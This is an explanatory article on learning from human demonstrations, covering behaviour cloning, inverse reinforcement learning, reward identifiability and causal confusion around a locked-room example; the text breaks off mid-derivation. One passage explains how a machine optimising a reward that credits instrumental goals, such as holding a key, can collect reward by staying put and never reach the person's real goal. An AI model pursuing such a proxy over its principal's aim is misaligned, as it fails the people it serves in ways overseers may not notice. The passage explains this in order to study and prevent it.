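# Learning from human demonstrations: recovering ultimate objectives or learning subgoals and instrumental goals

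## What a demonstration shows, and the goals a learner can take from it

Learning from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill or an objective by observing people perform tasks. A demonstration records the situations one person, the demonstrator, met while performing a task and what they did in each. Researchers turned to demonstrations largely because objectives are hard to write down. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) point out in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that it is difficult to specify by hand a numerical score that always leads a machine to the behaviour its designer intended. People's behaviour carries information about what they want, which a machine can try to extract.

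The same few seconds of behaviour are evidence about a person's next movement, the task they are trying to complete, and their reason for doing it. A learner must choose one of these, and the choice starts to matter once circumstances change.

### A person leaves a locked room

A person in a locked room fetches a key, opens the door with it and leaves. A camera records all of this, and a machine has to learn from the recording how to act in the person's place.

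A machine that watches a person get a key and open a door could learn to copy the movements. It could also learn the goal "get the key", the goal "open the door", or the goal of reaching whatever the person wanted outside, such as a bus, some air or a colleague down the corridor. In the room as recorded, all of these lessons produce much the same behaviour until the learned goal is met, so an onlooker would have trouble telling them apart. The differences would be easier to see if the door were already open.

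| What the learner took from the recording | What it does when the door is already open |
|---|---|
| The movements | Probably fetches the key and goes through the motions of unlocking, since nearly everything else in the room looks as it did before |
| "Get the key" | Fetches a key that nobody needs, and stops |
| "Open the door" | Nothing, because the door is open; or, if its score is for the act of opening, shuts the door in order to open it again |
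| What the person wanted outside | Walks out and leaves the key where it is |

Only the last learner does what the person would have done, and it had to guess the person's goal. The recording shows that the person got the key and opened the door, but it stops at the doorway and doesn't show why they left. If they left to catch a bus and no bus runs today, the right thing is to stay in, but a learner that had guessed they wanted some air would go out anyway.

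Infants pass a test much like the open door. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe describe experiments in which Gergely, Csibra and colleagues showed infants a coloured circle jumping over an obstacle to reach another object, until the infants were used to it. The experimenters then moved the obstacle aside. The infants looked longer when the circle kept to its old curved path than when it went straight, which psychologists read as a sign of surprise. A second group, who had watched the same jump with no obstacle in the way, looked equally long at both paths. The curve made sense as a means of getting past the obstacle, but when there was no obstacle, it might have been part of the goal.

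In another experiment they describe, an adult lit up a box by pressing it with her forehead. When her hands were free, most infants copied the head-press a week later. When she had wrapped herself in a blanket and could not use her hands, only a few copied it, and the others pressed the box with their hands. She acted on the box in the same way both times, but the visible constraint on her changed what the infants took her goal to be. The lock is the equivalent constraint in the locked-room example. If the person had fetched the key while the door was open, a sensible observer would conclude that they wanted the key.

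### States, rewards and values

The vocabulary here comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn to act to collect as much reward as possible. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, sets out the basic loop. At each step the agent is in some **state** and picks an **action**. It then receives a number, the **reward**, and enters a new state. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future. In the locked room, it consists of where the person stands, whether they hold the key, and whether the door is locked, unlocked but shut, or open. The actions include taking a step, picking up the key and turning it. A **policy** is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action.

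A **reward function** scores states or actions by how good they are in themselves. Suppose that the person cares only about being outside. Then being outside earns reward and everything before it earns none. To compare courses of action that pay off at different times, one adds up the rewards that follow a given moment and shrinks each according to its delay. The result is the discounted return:

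$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$, the **discount factor**, is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, delaying a reward by another twenty steps reduces its weight to about 12% of what it was, and at $\gamma = 0.5$ to about a millionth. A small discount factor therefore acts much like a short **planning horizon** (the number of steps ahead an agent looks when it chooses an action). For example, someone who looked only one step ahead and cared only about being outside would have no reason to walk over to the key.

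The **value** of a state is the total discounted reward to expect from that state onward. In this example, holding the key has no reward but a high value, because the person is then close to getting out. Philosophers make the same distinction between **terminal** goals, which are wanted for their own sake, and **instrumental** goals, which are wanted because they help to reach something else. A **subgoal** is an intermediate state that a person aims for on the way to finishing a task, such as having the key in hand.

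Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an AI assistant that observes Alice choosing vegetables over ice cream. She would make the same choice whether she likes the taste of vegetables or dislikes it and eats them for her health. The assistant should cook more vegetables if she likes them, but find a healthier ice cream if she eats them only for her health.

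Value depends on how the world is arranged, but a reward function can stay the same when the world changes. If a person only wants to be outside, the key loses all its value to them once the door is open, but their reward function doesn't change. This is the main reason for wanting to recover the reward function, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, call "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

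The textbook chapter gives a matching warning about chess programs. A designer should reward a program only for winning, not for taking pieces or controlling the centre, because a program rewarded for captures may find a way to make them while losing the game. Chess is an easy case because everyone knows the terminal goal, whereas a learner that has only a recording of somebody leaving a room has to infer that person's terminal goal.

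### From behaviour back to goals

**Behaviour cloning** trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state, without inferring a goal. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines **inverse reinforcement learning** (IRL) as looking for a reward function that would explain the demonstrated behaviour. A machine can then use that reward function to plan in situations the demonstrator never encountered.

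Inverse reinforcement learning does not by itself favour ultimate objectives over subgoals. For example, a reward for holding the key explains the first half of the recording.

What IRL cannot do without is a **demonstrator model**, an assumption about how a person's goals and beliefs produce their actions. An IRL algorithm, in the account of *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), takes such a model and inverts it. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* posed the problem for optimal behaviour: given someone who always does the best thing, which rewards would make it the best thing? Real people dither and slip, so much later work uses a softer rule, which goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality or noisy rationality:

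$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the action value, the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterward. Better actions are more likely, and $\beta$ sets how much more likely. At $\beta = 0$ the person acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. An action worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely at $\beta = 1$ and about 20 times as likely at $\beta = 3$. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form as the maximum-entropy distribution, the one with the fewest built-in assumptions about the person, among all the ways of choosing that get, on average, within some margin of the best available reward. A wider margin means a lower $\beta$.

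By Bayes' rule, the probability of a reward function given a demonstration is proportional to the probability of the demonstration under that reward function multiplied by the reward function's prior probability.

Suppose the person in the room had wandered over to the window before fetching the key. With a high $\beta$, the learner must infer that the person wanted something at the window. With a low $\beta$, it can attribute the detour to noise. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, built three models that explain such detours differently. The first assumes a single fixed goal, so it must treat every detour as noise. The second lets the goal change along the way, and the third allows a subgoal before the final goal. They showed 16 people 99 short animations of a dot moving through simple mazes and asked at various points where it was heading. The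 model with changing goals matched people's answers best in this experiment.

The result shows how much the goals people infer from behaviour depend on what they are willing to count as a goal. It is not evidence that their inferences are correct, because the dot had no goals.

The inference also depends on what else the person could have done. In some of the mazes the wall had a gap, and when the dot went around the wall anyway, people quickly judged a goal straight through the gap to be less likely. A demonstration is in this sense a choice from a set of options, and Jeon and colleagues note that the learner may get this set wrong because nobody lists it. For example, a learner that models a window as one that opens will take the walk to the key as evidence that the person did not care to climb out, but the walk is no evidence of that if the window is painted shut.

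More demonstrations help resolve some of this ambiguity. In an experiment by Baker and colleagues, sixteen adults watched a mouse run to a piece of cheese from several starting points. In one condition it ran directly, and in the other it always passed through the same unmarked spot in the middle of the box. The first run was identical in both conditions, and after it everyone leaned towards expecting the mouse to go straight to the cheese. With each further run, people in the second condition grew more confident that the mouse would make its detour again. Varying the starting point helped people distinguish the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching it by way of that spot, but it could not have revealed what the mouse wanted the cheese for.

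### Two meanings of "narrow"

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), has described two extremes for how far back along that chain a learner should go. At one extreme, called **ambitious value learning**, the system learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes. It could carry on pursuing the person's goals if they died tomorrow, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation that people would want. Over months and years, it might pursue radically different subgoals from the person's own because it calculates that those serve the person's real wishes better.

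**Narrow value learning**, at the other extreme, means learning the subgoals and instrumental goals that a person is pursuing now, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a particular bug without introducing new problems. The system may correct errors that the person would recognise as errors, but it does not pursue very different short-term goals on their behalf. Christiano thinks this approach could take AI systems further than it first appears. In the locked room, a narrow learner can help with the key and the door without knowing why the person is leaving or what further goal that serves, which an ambitious learner would need to know.

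Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, uses "narrow" differently. In *What is narrow value learning?* he defines narrow value learning as producing the behaviour people want within some limited domain, with no expectation that it will generalise to novel circumstances. His definition concerns what the system does, regardless of what it has inferred, and the domain can be as small as a person's taste in food or as large as their whole life. A commenter on the post observed that behaviour cloning counts as narrow value learning under Shah's definition but not under Christiano's. Shah agreed that the definitions differ, but thought they described the same thing, since a good enough clone would have to learn instrumental goals to work at all. He may well be right, but it is useful to ask whether a clone has learned any goals, and his usage makes that awkward. From here on, "narrow" therefore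 has Christiano's meaning.

### What each choice costs

Cloning needs a lot of data from the setting where the copy will work. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) compares several ways of predicting what real people do. A cloned policy predicted them far better than the noisy-rational rule did, but it needed vast amounts of human data from the specific environment. Shah describes the hope that IRL will need fewer examples and generalise a little. Evidence for near goals is the easiest to find, because every recording of someone leaving a locked room shows them getting a key. Evidence for ultimate goals is harder to find, because even a thousand more recordings that stop at the doorway would not show what the person went on to do.

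IRL takes more computation than cloning, which is ordinary prediction. IRL has to compare what the person did with everything they might have done, and the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the number of steps. Baker and colleagues' mazes allow up to nine actions per step, which makes about 2.5 trillion possible sequences of thirteen steps, before excluding those blocked by walls. Jeon and colleagues say that the exact calculation is often intractable and that researchers approximate it. Applying the choice rule one action at a time avoids the sum over whole paths, but it requires action values, and computing those means solving a planning problem for each candidate reward function. Plans that reach only as far as the next subgoal are shorter, so searching them takes less computation.

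That effort lets IRL transfer what it learns to new environments. Baker and colleagues argue that an observer who has stored only a person's policies can predict and imitate that person in a fixed environment, but can't adapt the policies when the environment changes. An observer who has inferred the person's reward function can use it to plan again. In practice the gain has been modest, according to Shah, who writes in *What is narrow value learning?* that most IRL work aims at imitation, and that the few algorithms built for changed conditions attempt only relatively small amounts of generalisation.

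Inferring a reward that transfers requires assumptions about why the person acted, and those assumptions can be wrong. A cloned policy avoids this risk because it makes no such assumptions. IRL can infer the wrong reward simply because $\beta$, the person's assumed level of rationality, is wrong. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating $\beta$ is particularly harmful. The learner then treats every mistake as a deliberate choice and infers a reward that explains it. The paper also reports that many known systematic biases resemble noise closely enough that estimating $\beta$ from data improves the inferred reward.

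The rule fits other mistakes less well. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) argues that modeling mistakes as noise on individual actions misses errors in people's goals and plans. If someone spends five minutes trying to force a door open because they didn't think of using the key, they have made one bad plan, but the rule counts dozens of separate mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that the rule also doesn't describe a person who is still finding out what they like. Modeling that person requires a further assumption about how their estimates of their preferences improve.

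The last problem arises when a machine optimises hard for what it has learned. Pure imitation limits a system to roughly the level of the person it copies, which limits its usefulness and, to some extent, the damage it can do. Optimising a learned reward function removes that limit. Marklund and colleagues show that in certain environments, rewarding a machine even slightly for a person's instrumental goals, alongside their ultimate ones, can produce about the worst behaviour possible. For example, a machine that gets a little reward for each moment it holds the key may collect more reward by staying in the room with it than by leaving.

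An onlooker would at least notice that. Mistakes about ultimate goals are harder to catch. An ambitious learner is supposed to depart from what the person would have done whenever it finds a better way, so strange behaviour is no longer a sign that it has learned the wrong thing.

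## Copying the demonstrator's actions

Behaviour cloning copies a person's actions without guessing what they were for. It suits skills that people can show more easily than they can describe. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly to grip a wet cup.

The first step is to cut the recordings into pairs, each consisting of a state and the action the person took in it. One pair from the locked room might be "beside the table, no key, door locked" and "pick up the key". The next step is to train a policy, nowadays usually a neural network, on these pairs. Training adjusts the network to reduce the log loss, summed over $n$ demonstrations of $T$ steps each:

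$$L(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{1}{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}$$

A step adds about 0.1 to the loss if the policy gave the person's action a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave that action a probability of 0.01. Developers use the same loss to train language models to predict text. After training, the system observes the current state, draws an action from the policy's probabilities, carries it out, and repeats this in the new state.

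This procedure doesn't represent any goal, yet a good copy still serves the person's goals. It fetches the key, opens the door and ends up outside, because that is where the person's actions led. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) make this precise in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. Minimising the log loss amounts to estimating the probability of each whole sequence of states and actions when the demonstrator is acting. If the copy produces the same sequences with nearly the same probabilities, it earns nearly the same reward under any reward function with a limited range, including one that nobody has written down. The copy can therefore get outside as the person did without inferring whether they wanted to catch a bus or get some air.

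Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, see this as a reason to consider imitation for very capable systems. They doubt anyone could be confident that a system had learned people's true goals, rather than similar goals that differ in some case nobody has found yet. It might be safer for the system to do what a trusted human would have done, given some time to think. But they worry that imitating an engineer designing a new jet engine might require a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to learn than engineering.

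### How small errors grow

A policy trained to copy a demonstrator learns only from states that the demonstrator's actions led to. When the policy acts on its own, one wrong action can take it to a state the demonstrator never reached, where it has no examples to follow and is more likely to go wrong again. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task.

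The argument is short. Suppose that the copy disagrees with the demonstrator on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of steps, measured in states the demonstrator visits, and that each step of the task costs between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, the chance of at least one disagreement is at most $T\varepsilon$. Until then the copy has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it has lost nothing. After that, assume the worst: it never recovers, and every remaining step costs 1. There are at most $T$ such steps, so, writing $J$ for the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ for the copy and $\pi^*$ for the demonstrator:

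$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T\varepsilon \cdot T = J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

With one disagreement per thousand steps, the added cost is at most 10 for a task of 100 steps and at most 40 for a task of 200 steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that some problems show this quadratic growth. This growth depends on the copy being unable to recover from its mistakes, and recordings of a competent person contain few examples of recovery.

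Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects those examples from the demonstrator. It trains a policy on the original demonstrations, then runs that policy and records the states it reaches. The demonstrator labels each of these states with the action they would have taken there. DAgger adds the new pairs to the old ones, trains again on all of them, and repeats. If a copy of the person in the locked room keeps walking into the corner, the dataset will soon include the person's actions for getting out of it.

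Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterward. Suppose the demonstrator starts in control of the whole task and hands over one step at a time to the copy. Each handover adds at most $u$ times the chance that the two disagree at that step, so $T$ handovers add at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the rate of disagreement in the states the copy reaches. If the demonstrator can correct any mistake within a few steps, $u$ stays small however long the task is. With $u = 3$ and the same error rate as before, the copy loses at most 0.3 more than the demonstrator on the 100-step task. But if the copy can drop the key down a drain, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than the earlier one.

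DAgger outperformed earlier methods in tests on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. However, the demonstrator has to stay available and answer questions about situations they would never have got into.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

For more than a decade, the usual lesson was that plain cloning copes badly with long tasks and that querying the demonstrator is the cure. Foster and colleagues showed that this lesson is too general. The older analysis bounds the error per step and then multiplies by the number of steps. They use the log loss to bound the chance that the copy and the demonstrator disagree anywhere in an episode. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state, this chance is the same whether one follows the demonstrator's path or the copy's, so moving from training to use costs nothing extra. With $J$ now standing for total reward, they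 prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $R$ is the largest total reward possible in an episode, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The episode length $T$ no longer appears. If the only reward is for getting outside, a longer route to the door needs no more demonstrations, provided it doesn't require a more complicated policy. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R = T$ and the loss grows in proportion to $T$, as it does for DAgger in favourable cases.

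The proof requires the demonstrator's policy to be among the candidates, and the small bound requires the learner to use the same parameters at every step. If the learner uses a separate policy for each step, the bound again grows with the square of the length, and DAgger helps again. If the demonstrator acts partly at random and every step carries reward, the number of demonstrations required can also grow with the square of the length, and querying the demonstrator does not always prevent this. Foster and colleagues also construct tasks in which the demonstrator's first move is very hard to copy but a wrong first move is easy to correct. In these tasks, querying the demonstrator saves an enormous number of demonstrations.

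In their experiments, copies learned to make a stick figure walk and to play the Atari game Beamrider, and the gap between copy and expert did not widen as the tasks got longer. It did widen in a task about closing brackets in the right order, where longer strings seem to require a more complicated expert. The experts were neural networks, and each copy had the same architecture as its expert, which guaranteed that it could represent the expert's policy. This can't be arranged when the expert is a human. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that cloning results depend strongly on task length in partially observable tasks, and suggests that this is mainly because the copy cannot represent the expert, rather than because data is short. The old warning therefore still applies to many recordings of people, who often see and remember things that the camera doesn't capture.

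The problem is worse for robots, because their actions are continuous quantities such as the speed of a joint. A learned policy can exactly match a choice between "left" and "right", but it will always be slightly off when it copies a speed. It then disagrees with the demonstrator at every step, so a bound on the chance of any disagreement is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a policy's error in use can exceed its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in stable systems, where disturbances die out by themselves. The proof uses two systems that can't be told apart from the demonstrations, where the right corrections for one destabilise the other. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands ended up working better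 than every learned policy.

The theorem applies to any smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations alone, whichever algorithm produced it. This includes such policies learned by inverse reinforcement learning without interacting with the environment.

Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain cloning can avoid this problem if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses an easy way to get that spread by adding random noise to the demonstrator's actions during recording. The demonstrator has to keep correcting small deviations, so the data include corrections without anyone having to label states afterwards. The paper also shows that **action chunking** works where the system is stable on its own. A chunking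 policy outputs a short sequence of actions before observing the state again, so there are fewer points at which its earlier errors can lead to worse actions.

Chunking also helps because people apparently react with a delay. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, examined 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A person's action was easiest to predict from the scene ten steps earlier. Policies that chose one action at a time from a delayed view did as well as chunking policies, or better. Cloning makes no assumption about why people act, but its simplest form assumes that they respond to the current state, and these demonstrators apparently responded to an earlier one.

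### Braking because the brake light is on

A network trained to copy a demonstrator can also predict the right actions from the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, in which a network learns to drive from images that include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, because a driver who is braking now will probably still be braking a moment later. A network that brakes whenever the light is on therefore gets a low training loss. On the road it never starts to brake, because the light only comes on after braking has begun. If the dashboard is masked in the training images, the same network has to rely on the pedestrian in front of the car.

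This is **causal confusion**, in which the policy relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action without causing it. The telltale sign is that the learner performs worse when given more information. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V using overhead images, with or without a record of the car's recent positions.

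| | Prediction error on unseen demonstrations | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without recent positions | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The policy with the extra information predicted the human driver's actions better than the policy without it, but drove a little over half as far. The collision counts varied a lot (±5.72 for the worse policy), so they would be weak evidence on their own. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in a more controlled experiment, in which they printed the previous action as a small number on the screen of Atari games. In Pong, the policy trained with the number visible had a lower prediction error but also a lower score.

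Testing a policy on held-out recordings cannot expose this failure, because the false cue works there too. The proposed remedy is to train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, try different subsets in the environment, and keep the inputs that lead to high reward. This took tens of episodes on two simple control tasks. Another version queries the demonstrator about the states where the candidate policies disagree most. It needed far fewer queries than DAgger, which took hundreds on one task and tens of thousands on the other to get similar results. However, this version was ineffective on the Atari games.

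Both versions depend on information that the recordings lack, and so do later remedies. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the very common case of policies that just repeat the previous action, and relies on knowing in advance that this action is the misleading cue. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the starting state to find out which inputs to mask. *GABRIL* (2025) uses a record of where the human was looking.

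Learning a reward function instead of a policy does not remove the problem. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which reward functions learned from people's preferences picked up false cues, even with many comparisons.

### What more recordings can and cannot add

A policy trained to copy a demonstrator who only encountered locked doors will probably still fetch the key when the door is open. Its training loss included no examples with open doors, and nothing it learned would make it act differently from the demonstrations.

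Collecting more demonstrations does not always improve a cloned policy. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) wrote scripted demonstrators that imitate the smooth, varied and occasionally mistaken movements of people. They ran these scripts in a simulator that produces up to 200,000 steps a second, so a policy could train on an effectively unlimited stream of fresh data. On two tasks, policies that chose one action at a time from the current state still failed almost completely, while policies that committed to 25 actions at a time did well. In other tests, going from 10,000 episodes to 30,000 or 50,000 from the same source made performance slightly but measurably worse, and a network four times larger did not reverse this. Park and Levine have no firm explanation, but one of their guesses is that a policy that overfits stays close to the nearest recorded movement and so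 avoids unfamiliar states. The demonstrators were scripts, so the results may not carry over fully to people, but they are evidence against the idea that cloning fails only for lack of data.

Varied recordings help more. If some show the person walking straight out through an open door, a copy can learn to do that too. Adding noise or deliberately changing the circumstances, such as switching the brake light on while the driver is not braking, also helps keep a copy from relying on false cues. With enough variety, a copy may handle so many situations that its lack of a reason for acting is seldom noticeable. But somebody has to think of each kind of change or record enough of life to include it, and the recordings must contain whatever the person was responding to. If the person stayed in because a phone message said the bus was cancelled, and the camera didn't catch the message, the copy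 will learn that people sometimes stay in for no apparent reason.

More data helps less with the other limit, that copying gives the learner no standard for doing better than the demonstrator. The log loss is lowest when the copy reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour, mistakes included. The guarantee from Foster and colleagues likewise concerns how far the copy falls short of the demonstrator, and it doesn't assume that the demonstrator performs well. Matching the demonstrator need not mean poor performance, however. *Physical AI* reports that human demonstrations have solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods in the same comparison could not.

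Recordings of many people might raise the limit on a policy's performance somewhat. If people all make different mistakes, a policy that always takes the most common action will make fewer mistakes than most of them, though it will keep the ones they share. Researchers can also discard failed attempts, as the collectors of the 90-task dataset did, but then the standard comes from whoever decides what counts as a failure. If the room has two exits and people use them equally often, a faithful copy will use each half the time, even if one route takes twice as long, because its training didn't include the goal of getting out.

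## Inferring a reward function, and what the demonstrations leave open

A cloned policy has no goal to guide it when its situation stops resembling the recordings. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a goal from the demonstrations, in the form of a reward function. The learner starts with a guess at the reward function, which can be random. It solves an ordinary planning problem to predict how someone with that reward would behave, compares the prediction with the demonstrations, and revises the reward to bring the prediction closer to them. It repeats these steps until the match stops improving.

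Suppose the learner's first guess in the locked room is a reward for standing at the window. Someone with that reward would walk to the window and stay there, but the person in the recording fetches a key and leaves. The learner therefore lowers the reward for the window and raises the reward for the key, the door or both, though the procedure so far does not determine which.

Methods differ mainly in how they revise the reward, according to *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022). Ng and Russell originally proposed choosing the reward under which the demonstrated behaviour beats every alternative by a margin. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relays the objection that this treats the demonstration as clearly better than every alternative. For example, wandering to the window before fetching the key is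 not clearly the best behaviour under any sensible reward.

Bayesian methods keep every candidate reward and apply Bayes' rule to each, given the demonstrations $D$:

$$P(r \mid D) \propto P(r) \prod_{t} \pi_r(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi_r$ is the policy that the demonstrator model predicts for someone with reward $r$. If the model predicts the same policy for two rewards, the product is the same for both, and only the prior can separate them, however many demonstrations the learner watches.

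**Maximum-entropy IRL** applies the noisy-rational idea to whole courses of action. Where actions have certain outcomes, it gives a course of action $\tau$ the probability

$$P(\tau \mid r) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

The learner can now adjust the reward to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. It raises the reward for whatever the person did more often than the model predicts and lowers it for whatever they did less often. A few demonstrations are usually consistent with many policies, and this method picks one of them. But Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many rewards can still explain that one policy.

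The most extreme example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every action optimal, including all the actions in the recording. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) mention another degenerate answer, which is to reward whatever action the person took in each state and give nothing for the rest. This rewards imitation, so a machine that optimises it has learned no more than one trained to copy the person directly.

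A model of a noisy demonstrator easily rules out the zero reward. Under that reward, the model predicts random behaviour, so with four actions in each state it gives a ten-step demonstration a probability of about one in a million. Rewards that explain purposeful behaviour by the wrong goal are harder to rule out.

### The locked room in numbers

Suppose picking up the key takes one step and going out through the door takes another. The discount factor is 0.9, and the first step's reward is not discounted. The person can take the key only once, and the episode ends when they go out. Reward A gives 1 for going out and nothing for taking the key. Reward B gives 0.9 for taking the key and 0.1 for going out.

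| | Reward A (door 1) | Reward B (key 0.9, door 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Door locked: fetch the key, then leave | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.99 |
| Door locked: stay idle | 0 | 0 |
| Door open: walk straight out | 1 | 0.1 |
| Door open: fetch the key, then leave | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.99 |

While the door is locked, both rewards make the recorded behaviour optimal, so a learner that assumes an optimal demonstrator has no evidence for choosing between them. Once the door is open, a machine with Reward A leaves directly, while one with Reward B still fetches the key, even though it is unnecessary.

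Cao and colleagues compare this to the Lucas critique in economics, according to which a model fitted to behaviour under one government policy may fail when the policy changes. Any reward compatible with people's observed behaviour is enough to predict what they do in the current environment, but predicting what they would do in a different one can require the actual reward.

A prior that favours simple rewards would select Reward A, because it has one term instead of two. That works in this room, but it would give the wrong reward for somebody who collects keys.

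### All the rewards that fit

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the whole set of rewards under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal, which they call the **feasible reward set**. They use a formula from earlier work that generates all of it. In discounted form it reads:

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big] - c(s,a)$$

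Two choices determine a compatible reward. The first is a number $V(s)$ for each state, which can take any value and represents an assumption about how well off the demonstrator is there. The second is a penalty $c(s,a)$ for each action, which is zero for actions the demonstrator takes and zero or more for actions they never take. These choices produce all the compatible rewards and no incompatible ones.

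In the locked room, Reward A corresponds to a value of 0.9 at the start and 1 with the key in hand, while Reward B corresponds to 0.99 at the start and 0.1 with the key in hand. The value of being outside is zero under both, because the episode is over. The two rewards therefore imply different values for holding the key, and the recording is compatible with both.

Estimating the whole set of compatible rewards postpones the choice among them, and Metelli and colleagues work out how much data this takes. The minimum number of samples grows with the number of states and actions and with the cube of the task's length, and it quadruples when the permitted error is halved. Sampling every situation equally often comes close to this minimum, but it requires being able to ask the demonstrator what they would do in any state, at any time. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) reports that with a fixed collection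 of recordings, the learner can only bracket the set between a smaller one and a larger one.

Noise in the demonstrator's behaviour helps here. Someone who always does the best thing never reveals how bad the alternatives are, which is why the penalties are free. Someone who is noisily rational does reveal it, by how rarely they take each one. Cao and colleagues prove that if the learner knows the exact probability of every action, each choice of values $v$ leaves exactly one possible reward:

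$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\big]$$

Here $\lambda$ is the amount of noise, or $1/\beta$ in the earlier notation. The penalties are gone, but $v$ is still arbitrary. Counting confirms this. In a room with ten states and four actions per state, the learner must infer forty rewards. The four probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies three independent numbers per state, or thirty in all. That leaves ten unknowns, one for each state, even with unlimited data.

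With enough recordings, a learner that knows $\beta$ could use the noise in the person's choices to tell Reward B from Reward A. Suppose that $\beta$ is 10 and the person has the key in hand. Under Reward A, leaving now is worth 1 and waiting a step before leaving is worth 0.9, so the person should leave about 2.7 times as often as they wait. Under Reward B, those options are worth 0.1 and 0.09, so the person should wait nearly half the time.

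### Credit that has to be paid back

There is another reward for the key that no amount of watching in the locked room can expose. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to construct it. Their method, **potential-based shaping**, starts by assigning any number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state. It then adds to the reward for each step the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one:

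$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Reward C is Reward A modified by a potential of 1 for every state in which the person is inside with the key, and 0 for all others. Picking up the key earns 0.9, and going out with it earns 1 − 1 = 0. Standing still with the key earns −0.1 a step, and putting it down earns −1. The demonstration still earns 0.9 in total, as it does under Reward A, and every other comparison the person faces also comes out the same. For example, with the key in hand, waiting a step before leaving loses 0.1 under both rewards. Yet an engineer who inspected the scores from the recording would conclude that the person wanted the key and had no interest in the door.

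The reason is that the added terms cancel. Over an episode of $T$ steps they sum to

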